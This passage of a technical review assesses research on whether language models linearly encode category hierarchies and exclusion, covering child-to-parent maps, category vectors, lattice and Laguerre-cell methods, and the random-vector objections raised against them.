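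They also varied the rank of W†, the number of directions it keeps. Scores peaked at ranks of about 150 to 250, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that hierarchical information lies in a low-dimensional subspace. However, Chanin and colleagues found a similar peak across many kinds of relations, including adjectives and their superlatives. The peak may therefore reflect the difficulty of inverting a matrix estimated from a few examples, rather than anything particular to hierarchies.

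### How demanding is the test?

Sakata and colleagues keep only the items that a model answers correctly in a multiple-choice test. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 25,037 of 27,971 places and 389 of 461 organisms at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of 4,464 research topics. The filter makes sense for studying how a model encodes facts it has learned. Because of it, the organism items on which the read-out fails, about 28%, are all ones that the model answered correctly. But a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact. Chanin and colleagues point out that GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood.

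A read-out could get some steps right from a shared word alone, since "Northern Africa" contains "Africa" and "media company" contains "company". Guessing is also easier at the top of a hierarchy, where there are fewer choices. With five continents, a random guess is right at least 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% among 168 countries. Both problems inflate the averages over depths, although Sakata and colleagues correct for chance where they report each depth separately. The organisms are a better test in one respect, because a name like "Cetacea" does not contain "mammal". The read-out correctly places dolphins in Cetacea but wrongly places Cetacea among the fish.

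The method always picks exactly one parent, which suits data where each entry has one parent. It therefore never has to detect that an item has two parents or belongs to none of the candidate categories. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation in their own method, giving the example of a film with several genres.

An intervention counts as a success if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one, which is a lenient criterion. If an edit lowers the probability of "France" from 90% to 0.1% and raises that of "Germany" from 0.01% to 0.2%, it counts as a success, although the model would almost certainly output something else. A causality score of 0.57 therefore does not mean that the model gave the intended answer 57% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues more strictly require the new answer to be the model's top prediction. The lenient criterion can't explain why LHE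 beats the baselines, since it applies to all of them.

A subtler problem is that the parent's vector may already contain information about the child. The prompt names the child, then lists the options, then gives the answer. These models process text from left to right, so a hidden state at "Egypt" can contain information about "Cairo" if "Cairo" comes earlier. The formula gives each pair its own parent vector, which suggests that Sakata and colleagues took the vector for "Egypt" from a prompt that also contains the city. *Basic usage*, the guide to Chanin's software library for these maps, also requires the subject to appear in the text of every training prompt.

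The direction for Egypt may contain traces of the Egyptian cities in the prompts used to compute it. It averages over all examples with that parent, including the child being tested. Any trace of one child would be weak for places, where Llama 3.1 8B has about 149 entries per country, but could be stronger for organisms, where it has about eight per group. These traces probably don't explain the whole result, because the averaging baseline uses the children's own vectors and still scores lower. A cleaner test would read "Egypt" from a prompt that doesn't mention an Egyptian city.

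Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and rank that gave the best average of accuracy and causality, the two scores they report. Unless they used separate items to make this choice, the scores are somewhat too high.

### Transfer between domains and depths

To test whether models have one linear code for "belongs to", Sakata and colleagues applied the map estimated on each domain, such as places, to the other domains, such as animals. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many combinations, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked. They also found that the subspaces of the hidden state that the maps read from overlap less between domains than within them. They conclude that the features that affect the model's predictions are specific to each domain.

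Accuracy may transfer between domains because the hidden states of children and their parents are already similar. Even when the map comes from another domain, the directions still use the parents' own vectors. If "Cairo" and "Egypt" have similar hidden states, a map that roughly preserves this similarity will pick Egypt even if the map does not represent hierarchy. The baselines do not include a comparison of the child's vector with the parents' vectors without any map, which would show how much accuracy comes from this similarity.

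Even within a domain, a map may not represent the relation it was estimated on. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a food to its country both extract a general "country of" property. The maps generalise only to relations that are close in meaning. If so, a map from Cairo to Egypt shows that a linear map can extract the country from a place name, but not that the model encodes containment linearly.

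The map depends on depth in the hierarchy as well as on domain. 坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) applied maps from one depth at another depth in Llama 3 8B. Their paper, *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*, is an earlier Japanese version of the same work and was not peer reviewed. For steps near the top of the hierarchy, accuracy was high whichever depth the map came from. Interventions usually worked best with a map from the matching depth, and those at lower levels weakened the most with other maps. The model therefore does not seem to have a single "go up one level" map that it can apply repeatedly, unlike the small example above, where the same M leads from trout to fish and from fish to animal.

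Sakata and colleagues nevertheless describe the similarity of hierarchies across domains as their main result. They base this claim on topological data analysis, which compares the shapes of point clouds without matching individual points. The method places a ball around each concept direction, expands the balls, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and disappear. It then computes a distance between the records for two domains, which is smaller when the shapes are more similar. The mean distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline. The baselines included nouns from film reviews, business reviews, programming questions and a general corpus of English.

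The comparison uses points that were processed differently. The points for the hierarchical domains are concept directions, which have gone through a low-rank pseudo-inverse, averaging and scaling to length 1, while the points for the baseline nouns are hidden states taken directly from the model. The hierarchical domains may have similar shapes only because they went through the same processing. A fairer baseline would apply the same steps to a relation that isn't hierarchical, such as countries and their currencies. The analysis also ignores which point is which, so two domains could have similar shapes even if the arrangement of their categories had nothing to do with containment.

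### Relations with several partners

The hierarchies above are many-to-one, since a country has many cities but each city belongs to one country. A linear map can represent many-to-one relations. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues include relations in which words on both sides have several partners. They took 40 relations from BATS, a collection of word pairs, and doubled the number of pairs.

For each relation, a matrix is fitted to send the joined vectors of every related pair to zero while keeping the squared length of every unrelated pair at 1 or more. The error is the average squared length of the related pairs after the matrix is applied. An error of 1 means that this average equals the minimum allowed for an unrelated pair.

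| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (a word and its grammatical forms) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation (a word and words built from it) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedic (country–language, thing–colour) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic (part–whole, antonyms) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The zeros are weak evidence that the models encode these relations linearly. A GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, so a joined pair has 600. The derivational relations have at most 202 related pairs each, which leaves at least 398 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. A matrix that uses only those dimensions sends every related pair to zero, whatever the vectors are. If each word has its own partner, random vectors would almost certainly pass the test too. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues gave random vectors to words that were missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and the error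 was still zero.

The nonzero errors also depend on how the relation pairs words. As with subset, shared partners create false pairs. For example, a matrix that sends India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English to zero also sends Britain–Hindi to zero. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that Hindi fits better than English as a language of India, and attribute this to English's looser association with India. But many countries share English, which could produce the same difference with any set of vectors. This would also help explain why the average errors for GloVe and the two neural models are so close.

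The hierarchies of Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem because each map covers a single step and each child has one parent. If one map had to cover several levels, "sparrow" would be paired with both "bird" and "animal", and the false pairs would return. Separate maps for each depth make a linear fit possible, but they leave out indirect pairs such as "sparrow" and "animal", which are needed to test whether the model's representation of the subset relation is transitive.

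## Do the vectors of broader and narrower categories show which contains which?

A linear map from child to parent needs example pairs for every step of the hierarchy. Another approach gives each category a single vector and checks whether the lengths and angles of those vectors show which category contains which. The best-known version, which Park and colleagues first posted in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, applies to unembedding vectors.

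### Choosing an inner product

Lengths and angles depend on the choice of inner product, and a model's predictions do not settle that choice. Let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y and λ(x) the final hidden state for text x. For any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, one can replace them with

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x).

The new inner product is ℓ(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities, and the predictions stay the same. However, the angles between vectors change. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if A doubles the first coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6.

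Park and colleagues use meaning to choose A. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other, like the language of a word (French or English) and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

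E[γ] is the average vector over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the vectors vary in each direction. Whitening moves the average to zero and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Gemma-2B, the main model in the study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

### One vector for each category

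A concept direction has no natural length, so subtracting the direction for "animal" from the direction for "bird" means little. Park and colleagues therefore fix the length. In the ideal case, the unit vector for "bird" has the same inner product b with every bird word and zero with every other word. They give the category vector length b, so its inner product with any bird word is b², the same as its inner product with itself.

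To estimate this vector, they use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the bird words lie close together and far from other words. If μ is the average of the whitened bird words and C is their covariance matrix, then

u = C†μ / ‖C†μ‖ and bird = (u·μ)u,

where C† is a pseudo-inverse of C. This gives less weight to directions in which the bird words differ from each other. If they differed equally in all directions, the category vector would just be the average μ. Some categories have only 50 words for 2,048 dimensions, so Park and colleagues use an estimate of C that leans towards this simple case.

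### Hierarchy as perpendicularity

The main theorem covers any pair of categories where the broader one contains the narrower one. The vector for the broader category is perpendicular to the difference between the two. With animal = (2, 0, 0) and bird = (2, 1.5, 0),

bird − animal = (0, 1.5, 0)
animal·(bird − animal) = 0
bird·(animal − bird) = −2.25.

Only "animal" is perpendicular to the difference, so the relation is asymmetric. The narrower category also has the longer vector, 2.5 compared with 2, because its vector is the hypotenuse of the right-angled triangle formed by the two vectors and their difference. In this ideal case, the two vectors alone show that "animal" cannot be the narrower category.

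The right angle follows from simple averaging. The animal vector has an inner product of 4 with itself and with every animal word. Birds are animals, so it also has an inner product of 4 with the average bird word. The difference between the average bird word and the animal vector therefore has an inner product of zero with the animal vector. This requires only a direction that has the same inner product with every animal word, and a list of bird words that lies inside the list of animal words.

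The theorem has three other parts. Let fish = (2, −1.5, 0). The difference between bird and fish is (0, 3, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. This matches the intuition that making a model more likely to mention animals should not favour birds over fish. The step from animal to bird is also perpendicular to the step from bird to a narrower category, such as sparrow = (2, 1.5, 1). The difference between animal and plant is perpendicular to the difference between bird and fish. Sibling categories form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

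The theorem states that a hierarchy implies right angles, but not the converse. Any vector of the form (2, a, b) would meet the right-angle condition for a narrower category than animal, so a test also needs pairs where neither category contains the other.

### The tests on Gemma and Llama

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet categories. They report most results for nouns in Gemma-2B and describe those for Llama 3 8B as largely analogous.

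They first checked whether the category vectors exist. After fitting each vector on 70% of a category's words, they scaled the scores so that members should get 1 and other words 0. For most categories, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, held-out members also scored near 0.

To test for right angles, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, but far from zero when they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category. They take this as evidence that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimension, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Two unrelated vectors would indeed fail this test. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and of equal length, like (1, 0)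 and (0, 1), the cosine between the parent and the difference would be −0.71.

The shuffled vectors are a stricter control, and they also gave right angles when Park and colleagues used all the words. The right angles in the full data are therefore no evidence about the model, since nested word lists produce them even when the vectors are meaningless. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that the narrower category's list no longer lay entirely inside the broader one's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

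They also compared all the category vectors with each other. Categories that are close in WordNet, including siblings such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors. After shuffling, parent and child vectors were still similar because their lists still overlapped, but sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular.

The last test adds a difference vector to the final hidden state. Adding the difference between animal and plant raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for a single pair of words could easily change by a factor of three. Because the vector is added after the last layer, the change in log-odds between two tokens is the inner product of that vector with the difference between their unembedding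 vectors, whatever the prompt. The test therefore measures the same geometry again in terms of probabilities, and does not show that earlier layers use it.

### The random-vector objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles and simplexes are trivial. They ran the code of Park and colleagues in three settings where they expected it to find nothing of the kind:

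- They asked ChatGPT for emotion words sorted under headings such as joy and sadness. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
- They made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. These gave the same right angles and simplexes as the animals.
- They replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The animal categories still formed the same shapes.

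Their explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening then makes the token vectors perpendicular, or very nearly so, whatever they were before. Take three tokens, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and invent a category "blegg" that contains all three and a category "lant" that contains only the first. If each category vector is the average of its tokens,

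blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
lant = (1, 0, 0)
blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The made-up hierarchy satisfies the theorem only if the vector for "blegg" is the average of its tokens. Golechha and colleagues use the sum, which gives −2. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B. Made-up hierarchies should therefore satisfy the theorem approximately.

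Golechha and colleagues also object to whitening itself. The definition of a causal inner product allows every pair of different concepts to be perpendicular, which would erase the differences a researcher wants to study. And if joy and sadness are perpendicular, subtracting the joy vector does not move the model towards sadness.

The emotion test is the weakest of the three. The theory of Park and colleagues requires the joy vector to score zero on every word outside the category, including sadness words, so it would predict a right angle. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are more damaging. They confirm the result of the shuffled control on the full data and mean the plots of animals, mammals and birds cannot count as evidence of learned structure.

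### What held-out words can answer

The objection does not explain the results on held-out words. In a random matrix, the vectors of some birds carry no information about the vectors of the others, so if a bird vector were fitted to half of the birds, the rest would score near zero. Held-out words did score near zero after shuffling, but they scored near 1 with Gemma's unshuffled vectors.

The objection does explain the value of −0.2 for shuffled vectors. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and each category vector is the average of a separate 70% sample. The expected cosine is then about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. It is negative because words in the parent's own sample score higher on the parent vector than the words the sample missed. The real vectors don't show this gap, so unseen animals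 score about as highly on the animal vector as the animals used to fit it. The right angles that survive the control and the scores of the held-out words are therefore the same finding, that each category has a direction that generalises to new words.

The theorem does not guarantee that sibling categories have similar vectors, so their similarity is separate evidence about how categories are arranged. Bird and fish in the example above have a cosine of 0.28, but (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0) would fit just as well under animal and have a cosine of 0. Random vectors do not produce this similarity either. The similarity shows that the arrangement of categories in Gemma reflects their meaning, possibly because related words occur in similar texts. But similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two categories contains the other.

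Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, reach a similar position. They accept that the right angles and polytopes arise trivially, but also find that trained vectors separate categories. On Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe on whitened unembedding vectors confused animals with plants 8.7% of the time. When they mixed the words of the two categories at random, the error rate rose to 49.6%.

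The direction of containment therefore lacks good evidence. Park and colleagues take the word lists from WordNet, and the list for "animal" already includes the birds. Even with separate samples, about 70% of the bird words go into the animal vector. A stricter test would fit "animal" on mammals, fish and reptiles only, and check whether the bird vector has the right inner product with the animal vector. The method also applies only to the final layer, because that is the only layer where Park and colleagues know how to estimate the causal inner product.

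### Lattices of shared attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define a category only by its members. Xiong also uses attributes, following formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that starts from a table of objects and their attributes:

| | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Has talons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
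| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trout | Yes | No | No |

A formal concept pairs a set of attributes with all the objects that have them, and the set must include every attribute those objects share. In this example, sparrow and eagle are paired with "lays eggs" and "has feathers", while eagle alone is paired with all three attributes. Adding attributes removes objects, so one concept contains another when its attributes are all among the other's. Eagles are birds because they have every attribute that birds share. The concepts form a lattice, meaning any two have a largest concept inside both (their meet) and a smallest concept around both (their join).

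In Xiong's geometry, each attribute is a direction with a threshold, and a category is the region that meets all its thresholds. These regions are intersections of half-spaces, which can represent a branching hierarchy that single half-spaces cannot. Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a concept lattice. But any table of which objects have which attributes produces one, even a table filled in at random, and Xiong treats this step of the proof as a standard result. The theorem therefore gives no evidence about language models. Such evidence would have to show that their vectors reproduce the right table and the right order of categories.

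Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet, which range from 1,009 concepts (events) to 7,704 (plants). WordNet does not list attributes, so OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 for each part and judged which concepts have each one. Each concept's vector is an average of last-layer hidden states over its tokens and synonyms. Xiong used linear discriminant analysis to find each attribute's direction, and set its threshold halfway between the average scores of concepts with and without the attribute.

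The directions recover the attributes fairly well. With Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 82.5% for animals and 71.5% for events. Random directions reached 45.3% and 48.6%, and a simpler method based on averages reached 63.7% and 63.9%. These results again support the most modest claim about linear hierarchy, that attributes such as "has fur" have linear directions.

To predict inclusion, Xiong gives each concept a profile π, which lists its inner products with the attribute directions, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

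Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over the attributes m, σ is the logistic function and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). In words, it is the average degree to which A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are strong in B. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Domain | Random | Averages | Attribute directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
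| Plants | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

These scores are well above chance, but the formula makes them hard to interpret. Suppose there are only two attributes, "has feathers" and "has talons", with a profile of (1, 0) for bird and (0.71, 0.71) for eagle. "An eagle is a bird" scores 0.67 and "a bird is an eagle" scores 0.62, so the true statement correctly scores higher. But "a bird is a bird" scores only 0.65, lower than "an eagle is a bird", even though it is true by definition.

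A profile of length 1 over 100 attributes has entries of about 0.1 in size. For numbers this small, the score is close to a constant plus two terms. One is proportional to the sum of A's profile and does not involve B. The other measures how similar the two profiles are, and is the same in both orders. The formula therefore distinguishes "a sparrow is a bird" from "a bird is a sparrow" almost entirely by comparing the sums of the two words' profiles. A word's sum cannot show which words a category covers, so the score must rely on similarity for that. Such a score could sort many WordNet pairs correctly without comparing attribute lists in the way the theory describes.

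The choice of false pairs then matters a lot. Similarity is enough to reject unrelated pairs, like sparrow and teaspoon, but to reject true pairs in reverse, the score has to get the direction right. Xiong does not describe how the test draws its false pairs. The attributes also bring in outside knowledge, because they came from prompting GPT-4o for ones relevant to classification within each domain.

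Xiong also reports that the method beats both baselines at finding the meet and join of two concepts, but the examples do not match set operations. The meet of sparrow and robin should be the empty set, because nothing is both, yet the top results include canary, thrush and titmouse. The formula may be part of the problem. The meet should have every attribute of either concept, so it should take the higher of the two values on each attribute, but Xiong uses the lower.

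### Cells and weights in the unembedding layer

Ma and Wolfinger look for inclusion using only the unembedding layer, without WordNet lists or attributes. At a hidden state z, the model predicts the token j with the largest score W_j·z + b_j, where W_j is the token's unembedding vector and b_j is a constant (zero in most current models). This divides the space of hidden states into one cell per token. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category as a union of cells.

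The cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to the nearest centre. Here each centre c_j also has a weight ν_j, and a point belongs to the centre for which ‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j is smallest. Setting

c_j = W_j/2 and ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4

turns this quantity into ‖z‖² − (W_j·z + b_j), so the smallest value belongs to the token with the highest score. This part is exact for any model with a linear output layer.

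For inclusion, they define how far a broader token B dominates a narrower token N:

ν_B − ν_N − ‖c_B − c_N‖².

They present a theorem that the cell for N lies inside the cell for B if the domination score is positive. This cannot be right, because the cells of a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram do not overlap. For example, in one dimension, let W_B = 3 and W_N = 1, with no added constants. The domination score is 1, but at z = −1 B scores −3 and N scores −1, so the point belongs to N's cell. The proof compares the two tokens only at the centre of N's cell and extends the result to the whole cell. A positive domination score means only that the model scores B above N at that centre.

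With no added constants, the score simplifies to ½W_N·(W_B − W_N). It can be positive in only one of the two orders, and only if the broader word has the longer vector. In Park and colleagues' scheme, the narrower category has the longer vector. These results are compatible because Park and colleagues average over whitened member words, whereas Ma and Wolfinger use the unwhitened vector of the word "animal" itself. Whether the broader category has the longer vector therefore depends on how the vectors are constructed, even within one layer of one model.

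Ma and Wolfinger first tried the score on the token "Dogs". The score separated words such as "puppy" and "barking" from words such as "Pets" and "Animals", while distance alone did not. "Barking" is associated with dogs but is not a kind of dog, so the score seems to reflect association as well as inclusion.

For the larger test, they rebuilt four WordNet categories using only single-token words. They subtracted the broader word's average domination over random tokens from its domination over each word in the category, and counted the word as correct if the result was positive. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of Xiong's method on two models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

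| Category | Phi-2: lattice | Phi-2: Laguerre | Pythia-70M: lattice | Pythia-70M: Laguerre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 55.8% | 73.3% | 46.2% | 92.5% |
| Plant | 41.9% | 88.4% | 34.2% | 90.2% |
| Event | 49.2% | 72.4% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| Cognition | 52.6% | 58.7% | 49.9% | 45.2% |

Ma and Wolfinger write that their score consistently beats the lattice method, but it does worse on cognition in Pythia-70M. In their tests, the lattice method is close to or below chance almost everywhere, although Xiong reports F1 scores of about 57% to 77% on larger models. The comparison changes the models, the words and the test, so it is weak evidence against Xiong's method. Some of the word sets are also small, with 93 animal words and 48 plant words for Phi-2.

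The test also does not check direction. As Ma and Wolfinger describe it, every word in a category counts as a true hyponym of the category's name, so the test includes no reversed pairs. Subtracting the average also removes the guarantee that only one order can be positive, so "animal" and "dog" could each dominate the other if their vectors are similar enough. The high scores for animals and plants may therefore reflect similarity to the words "animal" and "plant". Comparing them with the plain inner product on the same words would help show whether they do.

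### From real vectors to binary ones

Thresholds can turn a vector of real numbers into a list of zeros and ones. This makes inclusion easy to check, because sparrow falls under bird if sparrow's list has a 1 wherever bird's list has a 1.

A linear map, or any other map that preserves addition, cannot produce useful lists of this kind. Every real vector x equals x/2 + x/2, so an additive map f must satisfy f(x) = f(x/2) + f(x/2). In binary arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the right-hand side is zero for every x, so all words would get the same binary vector.

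Reading binary addition as "or", so that 1 + 1 = 1, also makes the words indistinguishable. Since x + 0 = x, f(x) must have a 1 wherever f(0) has one. Since x + (−x) = 0, f(0) must have a 1 wherever f(x) has one. So f(x) = f(0) for every x.

The binary coordinates therefore have to come from the threshold, which does not preserve addition. With a cut-off at 1, the number 0.6 becomes 0, but 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 becomes 1. The combined map is a linear map followed by thresholds, so each binary coordinate corresponds to a half-space and each category is an intersection of half-spaces, as in Xiong's model. Since fitted half-spaces can reproduce a hierarchy even on random vectors, a test of such a map would need held-out pairs and a comparison with shuffled word vectors.

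## Is exclusion encoded, or only the absence of inclusion?

A probe for "bird" should give a low score to "trout", because no trout are birds, and also to "pet", because only some pets are birds. A low score therefore does not show that two categories exclude each other.

### Four things that get called exclusion

Terms like "exclusion" and "incompatibility" can mean that two categories have no common member, that one category does not include another, that two words are opposites, or that a sentence contains a negation. Simple examples can meet one of these conditions but not another.

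| Pair | No common member | First not included in second | Opposite words | A negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, fish | Yes | Yes | No | "No bird is a fish" (true) |
| animal, bird | No | Yes | No | "Not every animal is a bird" (true) |
| dog, pet | No | Yes | No | "Not every dog is a pet" (true) |
| hot, cold | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Hot tea is not cold" (true) |
| buyer, seller | No | Yes | Yes | "Not every buyer is a seller" (true) |
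| sparrow, bird | No | No | No | "A sparrow is not a bird" (false) |

Probes for failed inclusion, opposites and negation do not test whether two categories have a common member. A probe for failed inclusion should accept the first five pairs, although three of them overlap. A probe for opposites should accept buyer–seller, which overlap, and reject bird–fish, which are disjoint. A probe for negation should respond to every sentence in the last column, including the false one.

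The confusion also occurs in research. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) calls the step from "person" to "man" a semantic incompatibility, because a person may be a woman. That label suits a method that checks whether replacing one word with another preserves meaning, but every man is a person, so the categories overlap. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares each concept's embedding with those of its hyponyms and of four random non-hyponyms. A non-hyponym of "bird" could be "trout", which no bird is, or "pet", which some birds are, so the comparison tests only inclusion.

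### Corners of a simplex

Park and colleagues' geometry seems to offer a natural code for exclusion, because it gives each sibling category its own corner of a simplex. They represent a list of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the smallest convex shape that contains the category vectors. Every list has such a shape, even {dog, sandwich, running}, which they give as an example of an unnatural list. For natural lists, they prove that the vectors are the corners of a simplex if the categories are mutually exclusive and, for any chosen set of probabilities, some hidden state gives the categories those probabilities.

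The proof for three categories shows that the vectors for bird, fish and mammal must form a triangle. If they lay on one line, no movement along that line could make mammal words more probable without also changing the ratio of bird words to fish words. If they form a triangle, a movement perpendicular to the side between bird and fish can make mammal words more probable while keeping that ratio the same.

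The proof assumes that the categories are exclusive, but the step from line to triangle uses only the fact that the model can vary one category's probability independently. That step would also work for overlapping categories, such as pet, predator and swimmer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three vectors almost never lie on one line anyway, which is why even nonsense categories formed simplexes in the tests described earlier.

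A small example shows that the category vectors alone cannot settle the matter. In the idealised theory, a category vector's inner product is its own squared length for every member and zero for everything else. Let

bird = (2, 0), fish = (0, 2)
sparrow = (2, 0), trout = (0, 2), teaspoon = (0, 0).

All the conditions hold. The vector (0, 2) could instead represent "pet" rather than "fish", with Polly, a pet parrot, at (2, 2). Polly has an inner product of 4 with both category vectors, as a member of both should. The category vectors are unchanged, and the only difference is that something now occupies (2, 2). Exclusion in this geometry is the absence of anything at that point. The two half-spaces overlap there in either case, since half-spaces are disjoint only if their normals point in opposite directions.

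Checking whether any word falls under both categories doesn't solve the problem. Many dogs are pets, but a list of words for kinds of dog and a list of words for kinds of pet could share few words or none. "Poodle", for example, does not belong on the second list, because some poodles are strays.

The angle between two category vectors is no better as a sign of exclusion. Park and colleagues expect siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" to have similar vectors, even though they exclude each other, because both vectors contain the animal vector as a component. "Bird" and "teaspoon" also exclude each other, but their vectors share no such component.

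The size of an intervention's effect also doesn't show whether two categories exclude each other. In Park and colleagues' test on the final hidden state, the log-odds of contestant words over scientist words rose by 14.42 on average, even though a scientist can be a contestant. The average rise was only 5.13 for animal words over plant words, which name mutually exclusive categories.

### Why next words compete

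These log-odds compare possible next words, and next words compete whether or not their categories overlap. The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Suppose that Rex is a pet dog, and that after "Rex is a" the only plausible tokens are "dog" and "pet", each with a score of 2. Each then has a probability of 50%. If the score of "pet" rises to 3, the probability of "dog" falls to

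e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 27%,

but Rex is no less a dog than before. The calculation would be the same for "bird" and "fish". It would even be the same for " dog" and " Dog", which are separate tokens for one word.

Separate yes-or-no questions avoid this competition because a model can answer yes to both "Is Rex a dog?" and "Is Rex a pet?". Within each question, the competing tokens are "yes" and "no", which are mutually exclusive answers.

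Sakata and colleagues' edits to hidden states also cannot show that the model encodes being in Germany as excluding being in France. The edit that moves Paris to Germany adds the direction for Germany and subtracts the direction for France, and the subtraction alone could explain why Paris is no longer in France. To test exclusion, researchers could add only the direction for Germany and then ask the model separately whether Paris is in France.

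### What recent studies have tested

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether language models' vectors encode disjointness, and no probe that separates exclusive siblings, such as dog and cat, from overlapping categories, such as dog and pet. Several studies test closely related questions.

Cao and colleagues assembled over 6.8 million combinations of a target word, a related word and one of six relations between them. The relations are hypernymy, hyponymy, whole–part, part–whole, synonymy and antonymy, with no class for siblings or disjoint categories. They found that the models' vectors reflect the properties of symmetric relations less well than those of asymmetric relations. Exclusion is also symmetric, but the finding may not extend to it, because the symmetric relations they tested were synonymy and antonymy, and antonyms are not typical exclusive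 pairs.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) uses 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 random pairs. It gives dog–table as an example of a random pair and describes it as having no semantic relation. Yet no dog is a table, so the pair is exclusive. The probe is trained to put such pairs in a "random" class and to put antonyms, the relation it recognised best, in a separate class. High accuracy therefore requires the probe to separate some exclusive pairs from others, not to recognise what they have in common.

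*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) mentions mutually exclusive categories once, when it describes the simplexes of Park and colleagues. Its own experiments use 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Kozlowski and Boutyline find each scale's direction by averaging the differences between the hidden-state vectors of ten pairs of opposites. They then compare the positions of 360 words on each scale with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In two Llama models, the correlations range from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8.

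This is good evidence that the directions match human associations, but the method builds in the opposition. Because each direction is a difference, a word that moves towards "beautiful" automatically moves away from "ugly". Kozlowski and Boutyline also prompt the models with a question about which opposite a word such as "piano" is more associated with, and scale the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1. Neither measure could show that a word is associated with both "beautiful" and "ugly".

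They also found that the cosine between two scales predicts how strongly people's ratings on those scales correlate. Angles therefore reflect which properties tend to occur together. But a low or negative correlation does not imply exclusion, since few pets are snakes but some are.

### Exactly one of two features

A debate among interpretability researchers about "exclusive or" shows what a linear code for exclusion might require. The exclusive-or of two features a and b is true if exactly one of them is true. Suppose that linear probes can read both features from a hidden state, as values of 0 or 1. A linear score can then also detect "both" (a + b ≥ 1.5) and "at least one" (a + b ≥ 0.5). To detect "exactly one", a score s(a, b) = pa + qb + r would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But

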